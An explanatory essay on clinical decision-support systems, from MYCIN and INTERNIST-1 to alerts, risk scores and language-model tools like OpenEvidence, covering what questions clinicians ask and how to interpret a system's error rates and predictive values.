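# How clinical decision-support systems change what clinicians need to know, the consultation and responsibility

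## What is a clinical decision-support system?

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses data about a particular patient to give a clinician advice, a warning or information relevant to that patient. The data may be anything from two laboratory values to an entire hospital record, and the output may be a number in red type, a ranked list of diseases or a page of prose. *Decision tools in health care* defines a decision tool by its "case-specific advice", updating Wyatt and Spiegelhalter's 1991 definition, which required at least two items of patient data. A textbook doesn't qualify because every reader gets the same page, and neither does a record system that only stores results.

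Early in the history of the computer, scientists and doctors hoped for perfect "doctors in a box", according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), a chapter of a health-informatics textbook. The programs built for this purpose in the 1970s were mostly diagnostic expert systems, which suggest diagnoses from knowledge written down by human experts. Most of them never left the laboratory, but they remain the best examples for seeing how a machine gets from findings to advice, because people can inspect every step.

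### Programs that hold experts' knowledge

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University, advised physicians on which organism was the likely cause of an infection and which drugs to give. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a program of 200 if-then rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. Most conclusions carried a certainty factor between −1 and +1. The program treated a conclusion as known to be correct at +1 and as disproved at −1. Zero meant either that there was no evidence or that the evidence for and against the conclusion balanced.

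One rule runs roughly as follows. If the organism stains gram-negative, and has the shape of a rod, and grows in air, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose that MYCIN already holds "gram-negative" with certainty 1.0, "rod" with .8 and "grows in air" with .6. It checks the three conditions in turn. Had any of them stood at .2 or lower, the program would have counted it as false and dropped the rule; Shortliffe's group chose that threshold by trial. Here all three pass, and MYCIN keeps the lowest value, .6, as its certainty in the premise as a whole. It then multiplies this by the rule's own factor, a step that *Rule Certainty Factors* sets out:

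.6 × .8 = .48

The system records the conclusion "Enterobacteriaceae" in the patient's file with a certainty factor of .48. If another rule supports the same conclusion, the system combines the two factors. For positive factors x and y, the result is x + y(1 − x), so the second rule adds less than its full value. For example, a second rule with a factor of .5 would raise .48 to .74.

The .8 in the rule is a certainty factor, an expert's judgement of how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis, rather than how often the hypothesis turns out to be true. So a certainty factor of .8 for a hypothesis means a factor of −.8 for its denial, whereas a probability of .8 would leave .2 for the denial.

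MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could establish the goal, then looked for the facts required to apply them. The physician therefore answered a series of typed questions, in an order the program set, and then received a drug recommendation. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows that the physician could interrupt by typing RULE to see the rule behind the current question, or WHY to see a fuller explanation.

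INTERNIST-1 covered a far wider field, all of internal medicine. The physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began it at the University of Pittsburgh, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reported more than 500 disease profiles, which took 15 person-years of work. A profile lists the findings that occur in a disease and grades each one in two ways. The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly the finding should suggest the disease. The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. Every finding also has an *import*, from 1 to 5, which measures how much the finding needs an explanation and is the same for all diseases. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives a massively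 enlarged spleen an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1.

The program turns these grades into points for and against each disease:

| Grade | Finding present, disease explains it (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present, disease does not explain it (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
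| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The program would score an invented patient against the profile for alcoholic hepatitis as follows. A history of alcoholism adds 10 points (evoking strength 2), jaundice adds 4 (strength 1), fever adds 1 (strength 0), and a liver biopsy with Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells, adds 20 (strength 3), for a total of 35. The program then subtracts 15 points because the patient has a normal appetite, while most patients with the disease lose theirs (frequency 4). It subtracts another 40 because the patient has a massively enlarged spleen, which the profile does not list. The disease's final score is −20. The program also adds bonus points to a disease if the knowledge base links it to a diagnosis that the program has already made.

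INTERNIST-1 judges a disease's total only against the totals of its rivals. Two diseases count as rivals if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. When the leading disease is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest rival, or has no rival left, the program concludes that the patient has it. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the gap is smaller, the program requests more findings, and which ones it requests depends on the size of the gap. With a lead of 46 to 89 points, it requests findings that would confirm the leading disease. When five or more diseases are close behind, it checks for findings that those diseases nearly always produce, to try to rule some of them out. Once it reaches a conclusion, which it cannot reverse, it sets aside the findings that the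 disease explains and starts again on the rest.

This simple arithmetic can count one disturbance twice. A patient with raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually has bilirubin in the urine too, and INTERNIST-1 counted both, which gave the most common explanation too high a score. The program also could not represent time, since the user entered the whole illness as a single list. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

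DXplain, a similar program from the Massachusetts General Hospital, first appeared in 1986. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, it held crude probabilities linking over 4,500 findings to over 2,000 diseases. The clinician enters findings and gets back a ranked differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain them), with reasons for each entry.

### The "Greek Oracle" and its replacement

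In the "Greek Oracle" model of diagnostic support, the physician enters the data, answers the program's questions and waits for a verdict. Miller came to think that INTERNIST-1 had been wrong to give physicians this role. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that the model was over-ambitious and had helped to keep expert systems out of practice. Shortliffe agreed a year later in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, although MYCIN had led its users in much the same way. He singled out the complaints that the model wasted the physician's special skill as an observer and gave the user too little say over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

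INTERNIST-1 was also slow and hard to access. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one case took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, on a distant computer for which few people could get an account. The project's members also came to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. Clinicians needed help with a particular step, but INTERNIST-1 was designed to handle the whole diagnosis.

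Quick Medical Reference (QMR) put the disease profiles of the earlier program INTERNIST-1, with their evoking strengths and frequencies, on a personal computer as a set of tools. At the simplest level, physicians could use it as an electronic textbook, for example to look up which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus. At the next level, it combined entries. Given a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR produced 135 ranked possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, at the top. The physician could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR sort the findings into three groups: those the diagnosis explained, those it led one to expect but the patient lacked, and those nobody had yet checked. The third level was a full consultation like INTERNIST-1's. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And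 Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, calls the program a "catalyst" and the clinician its "pilot", and argues that a fair test must therefore measure the two together.

A system's design determines much of what its user has to know. INTERNIST-1 required someone who could examine a patient well and translate the results into a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. The program did the rest, from choosing hypotheses to deciding on a diagnosis, and the physician had to either trust its conclusion or work the case out again. With QMR, the physician does the reasoning and decides what to ask and which of the 135 possibilities to pursue, which takes more knowledge at the start. A physician with no idea of what might be wrong can still enter the findings, but has little basis for these choices.

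It is hard to test whether this criticism explains why physicians stayed away, because QMR changed the speed, the hardware and the degree of control all at once. Some oracles have also done well. PUFF, a program that interprets lung-function tests, went into service in San Francisco in 1977, and its makers sold a commercial version to hundreds of sites. It produces a finished interpretation without anyone steering it, but the measurements come from the laboratory, the treating physician types nothing, and a specialist can correct the report before it goes out. Physicians may have disliked the hour and a half of typing before the verdict more than the verdict itself. Shortliffe's complaint about the physician's skill as an observer is strongest where the task is broad and much of the evidence comes from talking to patients and examining them.

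### Alerts, scores and image readers

Alerts and reminders run on data the hospital already holds, so clinicians don't have to type it in. They usually apply a short rule. For example, if a patient has diabetes, the system may recommend a new test of long-term blood sugar after six months if the last result was below 7%, and after three months if it was 7% or higher. The message often appears while the clinician is doing something else. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives the example of a physician who orders a blood transfusion and sees a message that the patient's haemoglobin is above the threshold for one. To go ahead, the physician must enter a reason, such as active bleeding.

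A risk score turns facts about a patient into a number that represents the chance of some event. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a common score for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives two points for an age of 75 or more and one each for high blood pressure and diabetes, among other items. A 76-year-old man with both conditions and nothing else on the list scores four. Other scores use dozens of variables from the patient's record and give a percentage. INTERNIST-1 also added up points, but its evoking strengths were largely the opinion of senior clinicians, whereas the makers of a modern risk score normally fit or check the weights against outcomes in a large group of earlier patients.

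Image-reading programs analyze X-rays and scans using patterns learned from examples instead of rules written by people. Developers give a neural network, a program with many adjustable weights, thousands of images along with the correct reading of each. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's output is close to those readings. The network then computes a score for each new image, and if the score passes a threshold, the program marks the suspicious area for the clinician or moves the image up the queue.

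Somebody has to set that threshold, and it trades one kind of error for another. Four terms describe the trade. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The *base rate* is the share of the whole group who have the condition. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have it, and this is the figure that a clinician with a flagged patient needs. It follows from the other three:

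positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, it will flag 90 of the 100 ill people and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 healthy ones. Of these 585 flags, 90 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the same software would flag 1,800 ill patients and 400 healthy ones out of every 10,000, and its positive predictive value would be about 82%.

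These terms also help explain a weakness in the older programs. Miller compares INTERNIST-1's frequency to sensitivity and its evoking strength to positive predictive value. Positive predictive value depends on how common a disease is where the system is used, but INTERNIST-1 stored one evoking strength for each pairing of finding and disease, wherever the patient came from. An evoking strength that suits a university hospital may therefore be too high for a village practice.

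### Language models

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. The clinician types or pastes in a description of the case in any words, so there is no vocabulary of 3,550 findings to learn. The model computes which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The clinician sees fluent prose, perhaps with a differential diagnosis and a plan, but has no disease profile to look up and no rule to display. A physician who typed RULE into MYCIN got the rule that had prompted the question. When a clinician asks a language model "why?", it generates more text, which may or may not describe how it produced the first answer.

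Retrieval-based tools partly address this difficulty. They search a collection of documents, such as journal articles or guidelines, then pass the most relevant extracts to a language model along with the question. The answer comes with citations, so the clinician can check it against the sources. By the definition at the start, the same tool is a reference work when a clinician asks for the usual dose of a drug, but a decision-support system when the question is about a particular patient, such as what dose to give a woman of 80 with failing kidneys.

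The division of work between clinician and machine depends less on the technique than on what the software does with its result. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* contrasts passive systems, which only highlight information, with active ones, which make suggestions. Three programs could apply the same rule and threshold to a low haemoglobin value and still leave the physician with different work. One that shows the value in red *informs* the physician, who must know what it means and what to do about it. One that advises a transfusion *recommends*, and the physician has to judge whether the advice fits the patient. One that places the order itself *acts*, and "support" no longer quite describes it, as with systems that prescribe without a clinician.

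Clinicians can use a language model as an oracle or a catalyst, and they choose which each time they use it. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with general-practice trainees in Germany, found that trainees used language models in unclear cases to look for diagnoses they had not yet thought of. They typically formed their own view first and then used the model to check or challenge it. One described being inspired by the model without being persuaded. This is more or less the role that Miller and Masarie wanted for the physician, but it depends on the trainee's habit, and nothing in the software would stop the same person from pasting in the case and accepting the top answer. The interviews are trainees' own accounts of what they do, and do not show how many physicians use language models or how often trainees consult the model before forming their own view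 when they are busy.

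## Which questions do clinicians have, and which do systems answer?

The German trainees turned to a language model when they already knew that a case was unclear. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to count how often clinicians recognize such uncertainty, usually by asking them about patients they have just seen. The counts matter because most decision-support systems, apart from alerts, provide information only when a clinician asks for it.

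### Counting questions

*Information needs in office practice* (Covell, Uman and Manning, 1985) studied 47 physicians, who estimated on a questionnaire that they needed new information about once a week. In interviews during a half-day of ordinary practice, they raised about two questions for every three patients. They got answers to only 30% of these during the visit, usually from a colleague.

Ely and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care*, followed 103 doctors in Iowa and collected 1,101 questions, about one for every three patients. The doctors looked for an answer straight away in 36% of cases, spending less than two minutes on average, and usually found an answer when they looked. Ely's group also classified the questions by form, removing the particulars so that a question about the dose of amoxicillin became "What is the dose of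 drug x?" The version they published in 2000 sorted some 1,400 questions into 64 types. The most common was "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" (11%), followed by questions about the cause of a symptom and about the right test for a situation (8% each). A developer can design a way to answer each type of question without knowing in advance which drug or disease a doctor will ask about.

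Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman (2014), in *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care*, reviewed 72 studies and pooled 11 in which researchers had interviewed clinicians after each visit. Clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51% of them, and found answers to 78% of those they pursued. At these rates, clinicians seeing 100 patients would raise 57 questions, pursue 29 and find answers to about 23, leaving 34 open. Of all questions, 34% concerned drug treatment and 24% concerned the possible causes of a symptom or finding. These are averages over very different settings, and the 95% confidence interval for the share pursued runs from 36% to 66%. The answers clinicians found were not necessarily correct. Del Fiol and colleagues also noted that these findings had stayed fairly stable over time, although online references had become widely available.

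Other methods of counting clinicians' questions give very different numbers. *Protocol for the Quick Clinical study* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2006) cited estimates of one to six questions per patient encounter, depending on the setting and how researchers counted. An interviewer who asks after every visit can record small uncertainties before the clinician forgets them, but may also prompt the clinician to voice doubts that would otherwise have passed.

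Questionnaires may overstate how often clinicians pursue their questions, because people easily forget a question they dropped after ten seconds and may want to look diligent. In *Unanswered clinical questions* (Brassil, Gunn and colleagues, 2017), a survey of staff at a Massachusetts health system, 88% of the 292 respondents said they often or always pursued their questions. In the interview studies, clinicians pursued about half of their questions. Only 18% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and they may have been the keener searchers.

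In *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 doctors and 20 nurses once each, at the end of a clinical session. Of the 45, 29 recalled having had a question, and 21 of those had resolved all their questions during the session. The doctors who had questions recalled a median of two. At the review's rate, ten patients would have produced five or six, so forgetting may explain some of the gap, although the clinics and the sampling also differed.

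Search logs don't depend on memory, but each log covers only one source. Seguin, Haynes and colleagues (2020), in *Translating Clinical Questions by Physicians Into Searchable Queries*, recorded every search that 908 clinicians made on a medical search engine over six months. The clinicians made 1,085 searches, little more than one each, and in half of them opened none of the results. The log didn't include any questions they took to Google or to colleagues.

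### Why clinicians drop questions

The main barriers to pursuing questions in the 2014 review were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer exists. In Brassil's survey, 80% of respondents blamed time pressure for a question they had not pursued, 47% had forgotten it, and 28% said that searching was not integrated into their work. Doubt also makes the time problem worse, because a clinician who expects a four-minute search to succeed half the time can expect to spend an average of eight minutes per answer.

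For *Clinical questions in primary care* (2022), Dias, Jasmins and colleagues asked 31 doctors in two Lisbon practices to write down their questions on anonymous forms, so that nobody would feel pressure to impress an interviewer. The doctors supplied 238 questions, of which 206 were usable. Two researchers then looked for the answers, starting with regularly updated summaries of clinical evidence, such as UpToDate. They answered 191 of the 206 questions (92.7%), nearly all from the summaries.

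The doctors' doubt was therefore mostly mistaken, at least for questions from two teaching practices. Their worry about time was more justified. The median search took 4 minutes and the longest took 16.5, and the searchers had no patient in the room. Dias and colleagues mention an earlier observation that clinicians will not start a search they expect to take more than 90 seconds.

An answer can also leave the decision open. Of the 206 questions, 132 were *background questions*, about general knowledge of a condition, test or treatment. The other 74 were *foreground questions*, about specific knowledge to inform a decision, such as whether one treatment works better than another. Only 11 of these led to a strong recommendation, and 18 led to a weak one. For the rest, the source gave no grade or a grade did not apply.

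In Lisbon, doctors with less than ten years of experience asked most of the background questions (99 of 132). In Seguin's log, however, background questions made up nearly as large a share of senior physicians' questions (54%) as of residents' (58%). Seguin and colleagues suggest that senior physicians still ask them because an expert in one field needs the overall picture when a patient has a problem from another.

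### Patient facts, medical knowledge and unnoticed needs

Most of these studies concentrate on medical knowledge. Ely's group excluded questions that the patient's record would answer, such as the last potassium value. Clinicians also need these facts about individual patients, which textbooks don't contain. One nurse in Singapore needed to know whether a doctor had referred a patient to a specialist. Clinicians there looked up patients in the national electronic record, which one doctor found much faster than telephoning. Sometimes they had to wait for the patient to come back, and several questions went unanswered because the patient missed the appointment.

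A clinician can also need information without noticing. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic without knowing that it interacts with the patient's blood thinner has an information need but no question to report to an interviewer or type into a search engine. Someone else would have to discover the need by comparing the prescription with the patient's record and the evidence. The figure of 0.57 questions per patient therefore includes only the needs that clinicians recognised, and it doesn't indicate how many they missed.

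| System | Who starts it | Facts about the patient | Medical knowledge | Needs the clinician has not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | Clinician | None | Yes | Only by chance |
| Infobutton | Clinician, with a click | Uses a few to choose links | Yes, through the links | Rarely |
| Alert | Software | Those in its rule | Only what the rule contains | Yes, if someone has written a rule for them |
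| List of suggested diagnoses | Usually the clinician | Those the clinician enters | Yes, about possible causes | Diagnoses not yet considered |
| Question-answering tool for the record | Clinician | Yes | Little | Rarely |
| Conversational reference tool | Clinician | Those the clinician enters, unless it has access to the record | Yes | Sometimes, if the answer adds something |

An *infobutton* is a link beside an item in the patient's record, such as a drug or a test result. When the clinician clicks it, the software sends the item's name, and often the patient's age and sex and the clinician's current task, to a program that selects matching pages from reference works. For example, the infobutton beside warfarin in an 80-year-old woman's drug list might lead to pages on dosing in older people and on interactions. A classification like Ely's has a practical use here, because the program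 can offer the questions that usually arise about a drug when someone is prescribing it. The clinician doesn't have to type a query or choose a source, but must still suspect that there is something to look up, click the link and read the page.

An alert can warn clinicians about a problem they don't suspect. For example, it can flag a dangerous combination of an antibiotic and a blood thinner because both drugs are in the record and someone has written a rule about the pair. It misses dangers that no rule covers, and those involving drugs that the patient buys without a prescription and that aren't in the record.

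Diagnostic programs such as DXplain lie in between. The physician has to recognise that the case is puzzling and enter the findings, but doesn't have to know which disease to ask about. A reference work is much less useful here, because a reader who hasn't thought of a disease has no reason to look it up.

Some newer tools answer questions from the patient's own record. *Toward Human Centered Interactive Clinical Question Answering System* (2025) describes systems that turn a clinician's question into a database query, which makes them precise but inflexible. It also describes systems that use a language model to search the written notes. The Singapore nurse could have learned about the referral from such a tool if somebody had recorded it. Developers have done little to evaluate these systems with physicians.

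### When an answer takes seconds

OpenEvidence, a US company, runs a retrieval-based conversational reference tool of the same name. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a review by a librarian and a library assistant, note that a single question can include several conditions and treatments. Below the answer and its references, the tool suggests follow-up questions, which could alert clinicians to something they had not thought to ask. Advertising funds the tool, which is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada.

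Such a tool makes asking easier because the search is short, the clinician has no chance to forget the question, and a language model nearly always produces some answer, whether or not good evidence exists. One would therefore expect clinicians to pursue many more of their questions.

Use has grown fast, though the most quoted figures come from the company. Its representatives told NBC News in May 2026 that roughly 650,000 US doctors actively used the platform, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. In October 2026 Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of the platform's records in *JAMA*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports from the study that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users rose from 355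 to 703,265. Only 556,200 of the clinicians were physicians, fewer over two and a half years than the 650,000 doctors the company had described as active users in May, so the company probably used a broader definition of a doctor or of use. The study also has ties to the company. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, notes that three of its authors work there and that the *JAMA* Network licenses articles to the platform.

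The study's figures on what clinicians ask resemble those in the 2014 review. In the study, about 33% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. In the review, drug treatment alone accounted for 34%, and the causes of symptoms and findings for 24%. The categories differ too much for an exact comparison, but treatment leads in both. INTERNIST-1 and its successors, by contrast, were built to help with diagnosis. Other small samples vary. For *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), users of a different conversational assistant kept diaries in which they could tick several boxes per entry. In 90 entries, they ticked "treatment advice" 47 times and "disease details and differential diagnosis" 46 times.

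Physicians ask general-purpose chatbots a different mix of questions. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classified 106,942 queries that 989 physicians, most of them in China, sent through a website in 2023 and 2024. About 60% concerned medical research, including much translation and editing, and 12% concerned clinical practice. The clinical share was 26% on mobile phones and 11% on computers, which fits the idea that clinical questions come up on the move. These physicians were using older models on a site they had not joined specifically for clinical answers, so the figures are a poor guide to how doctors use OpenEvidence.

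Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions in the *JAMA* study fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool most, relative to their numbers in the workforce. In Singapore, clinicians had taken many such questions to a colleague, which one nurse called "the laziest method" because the colleague was next door. A tool on a phone is even easier to reach, but a colleague can ask about the patient and may notice that the question is the wrong one. Clinicians asking about another field are also less able to tell whether an answer is sound (see the next section).

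Whether clinicians now pursue a larger share of their questions is unknown. Physicians used OpenEvidence for 30 million questions and consultations in a month, by the company's count, according to a *New York Times* report that the Miami Herald carried in June 2026. That is about 43 for each of the 703,265 monthly users, or two per working day, and about five times the 8.7 searches a month that Coiera and colleagues recorded for an earlier online evidence system. But at the rates in the 2014 review, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have about 11 questions and pursue six of them even without the tool. All the questions put to OpenEvidence could therefore be ones that doctors would previously have taken to UpToDate, Google or a colleague.

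Query logs cannot settle this, because they omit the questions that clinicians don't pursue or ask elsewhere. Researchers would have to repeat the post-visit interviews with one group of clinicians who use the tool and another who don't. The 2025 and 2026 query analyses do not include such a comparison.

A fast answer may not be a good one, and studies disagree on which systems answer best. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose language models to 620 questions that doctors had really asked. Without knowing which system had produced each answer, they preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, where its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points, and on four other measures. The study measured which answers specialists preferred, and a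 preferred answer can still be wrong. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the raters, and only about 1% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. Vishwanath and colleagues, using questions from a hospital's own chatbot and 12 raters, had found the general-purpose models better. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only eleven evaluations of the tool up to January 2026.

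### What clinicians enter about the patient

A conversational tool can tailor its answer to a patient only if someone supplies the patient's details. Anupam Jena, an author of both the *JAMA* study and the comparison by Feng and colleagues, told NBC News that 60% of OpenEvidence searches are about how to make clinical decisions. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) describes these searches as a physician giving a patient's profile and asking what to do. That may be typical, but a doctor can also search for help with a decision without mentioning the patient.

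The public sample does not show how much of the tool's use is decision support in the strict sense and how much is reference reading. Feng's group drew half of their questions from those that contained patient information and half from those that did not, so the proportion reflects the design. They also excluded follow-up questions and any that might identify someone, and had a language model lightly rewrite the rest. Most of the 20 examples they print could come from a textbook, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass. Another, based on a case, is which antifungal cream suits a skin fold that contains a draining wound.

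Clinical details differ from identifying details. Telling the tool that a patient is a woman of 80 with failing kidneys helps it to answer, but giving her name only puts her privacy at risk. Qiu and colleagues searched their queries for names, places, dates and other identifiers and found some in 2.7%, mostly where physicians had pasted in text for editing. We can infer little from this figure about how often physicians described a case without naming anyone.

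The rules on what patient information clinicians may enter have been inconsistent. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, quote terms of use, consulted in January 2025, that require users to keep protected health information (health data that can be linked to a person) out of their questions. In April 2025 the company announced that it complied with the US health privacy law and that clinicians could upload such information securely. MaineHealth, a hospital group, was still telling its doctors not to upload it in May 2026, and Martyniuk and McNeil warn that the company does not claim to comply with the Canadian law.

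Entering a detail does not guarantee that it will affect the answer. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), eleven clinicians in six countries put standard cases to OpenEvidence, starting each query with their institution and country. They rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. Yet most of the references came from the United States wherever the clinician was, and for a child with a fever in Kenya the tool's differential diagnosis left out malaria. A doctor who had just arrived from abroad might need reminding of malaria, though a local one hardly would. The cases were invented and the researchers rated the answers themselves, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

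## What must a clinician know to judge the advice?

A doctor who knows that malaria is common in Kenya can correct a tool's list of diagnoses that leaves it out. If the doctor also knows that the tool draws mostly on American sources, they can expect such a gap and look for it. To judge a decision-support system's advice, a clinician therefore also needs to know which patients' data its developers used to build it, how often it errs in patients like the current one, what information it did not have, and what its output means.

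### What clinicians ask

To find out how doctors want to be introduced to a new system, Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer (*Hello AI*, 2019). The pathologists wanted to know the network's strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had optimised it to do, as well as the reasoning behind particular predictions. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. If they know that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely, they can allow for it, and they wanted to be able to do the same with a machine.

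Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk ranking for a patient who looked well. Both groups wanted to see which of the patient's measurements had driven the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own view and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know what the model had left out, such as part of the patient's history. They could accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short.

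Some explanations that computer scientists favour did not appeal to clinicians. Examples of similar earlier patients might help when there is time to make a diagnosis, but not in an emergency. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that highlighting a patient's age is no help if the clinician would do the same thing at any age, no matter how much age affects the score.

The pathologists put more weight on the system as a whole, while the Toronto clinicians put more on the individual prediction. Their tasks may explain the difference, since a pathologist can look again at the area of the slide the network has marked, whereas a doctor who gets an unexpected alarm doesn't know where to look. Both samples were small, and most of the Toronto clinicians already knew something about machine learning. The interviews also record what clinicians want to know, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

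Google's team tested the second point, in a limited way, when it wrote training materials for the prostate system. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, report that the usual performance figures did not help pathologists tell when to trust the system over themselves, because they didn't know how their own performance compared. The pathologists wanted to know how likely they were to be grading a cancer too high when they judged it to be grade group 2.

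The developers compared the system with general pathologists and found it better at telling grade group 1, the least aggressive, from grade group 2. They therefore advised pathologists who are unsure between the two groups to consider the system's suggestion carefully when it is group 1, because pathologists tend to grade these cancers too high.

Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the system, and 17 of them later answered questions about the training. Nine of the 17 mentioned this advice. With the system, they graded 78% of cases correctly, against 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, which makes it less likely that the first group were simply better pathologists. But Cai's team made the comparison after the fact, and people who remember the training may also pay closer attention to the system. The study supports giving clinicians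 a rule for when to rely on a system, but it doesn't establish how much the rule helps.

Cai's team also could not answer some of the pathologists' questions. The pathologists wanted to know how the system performed on crushed tissue and other cases that people find hard, but nobody had labelled the images that way, so the team had no figure to give. The team also tried a list of questions on the developers of a different model. When the list asked for the model's inputs, an engineer wrote "images and metadata". The team got a more useful reply by asking, "What inputs does it not take in that a doctor would normally consider?" The engineer then mentioned that the model had not learned from information about how a disease progresses over time.

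### From an error rate to a patient

Suppose a clinician does get the usual figures, sensitivity and specificity, for a system that looks for a disease on scans, and both are 90%. The table shows the results for 1,000 scans from a screening programme in which 2% of people have the disease, and for 1,000 scans from a specialist clinic in which 20% do.

| Base rate | People with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Missed cases among the unflagged |
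|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

A clinician who moves from the clinic to the screening programme and still treats each flag as probably right will be wrong for about five in every six flags. The developer can't supply the base rate, because it depends on which patients the hospital sees.

Clinicians can do the calculation in their heads if they use odds. A person with the disease is nine times as likely to get a flag as a person without it (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Odds of 2 to 98 become 18 to 98, and odds of 20 to 80 become 180 to 80. The same step works for an individual patient. If a doctor estimates a 5% chance of disease from the patient's symptoms, the odds are 5 to 95. A flag raises them to 45 to 95, or a chance of about 32%.

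This is valid only if the doctor's 5% and the system's flag rest on different evidence. If the system has already used the symptoms that worried the doctor, multiplying by nine counts them twice, much as INTERNIST-1 counted one disturbance of bilirubin twice. To combine the system's advice with anything else, a clinician therefore needs to know what information the system used. If it didn't have the patient's symptoms, they are a reason to depart from its result, but if it did, adjusting for them again will overcorrect.

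An overall figure for sensitivity can also hide a group of patients in whom the system does badly. If it catches 95% of cases in four-fifths of patients and 70% in the remaining fifth, its overall sensitivity is 90%. A clinician with a patient from the smaller group needs to know the 70% figure. Clinicians don't agree on which groups matter. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists in 2020 and 2021 about a system that treats men and women separately. Three were very positive about this, while another three accepted that symptoms differ between the sexes but doubted that the diagnosis required separate algorithms.

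That system is meant to rule a disease out, so its users need the last column of the table more than the one before it. In the screening programme, a patient whose scan is not flagged still has a 0.2% risk of the disease, and most clinicians would stop testing at that point. In the specialist clinic the risk is 2.7%, or one patient in 37, and whether that is low enough to stop depends on what the disease does and how burdensome the next test is. A screen that showed only the word "low" would not distinguish these two risks.

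Even when the advice is a percentage, clinicians have to know what the figure refers to, including the period it covers. The cardiac-arrest alarm in the Toronto interviews predicted an arrest within minutes, and a figure for the whole hospital stay would call for a different response. The figure also has to be *calibrated*: of every 100 patients to whom the system gives a 30% risk, about 30 should go on to have the event. A system can rank patients in the right order and still give all of them figures that are twice as high as they should be.

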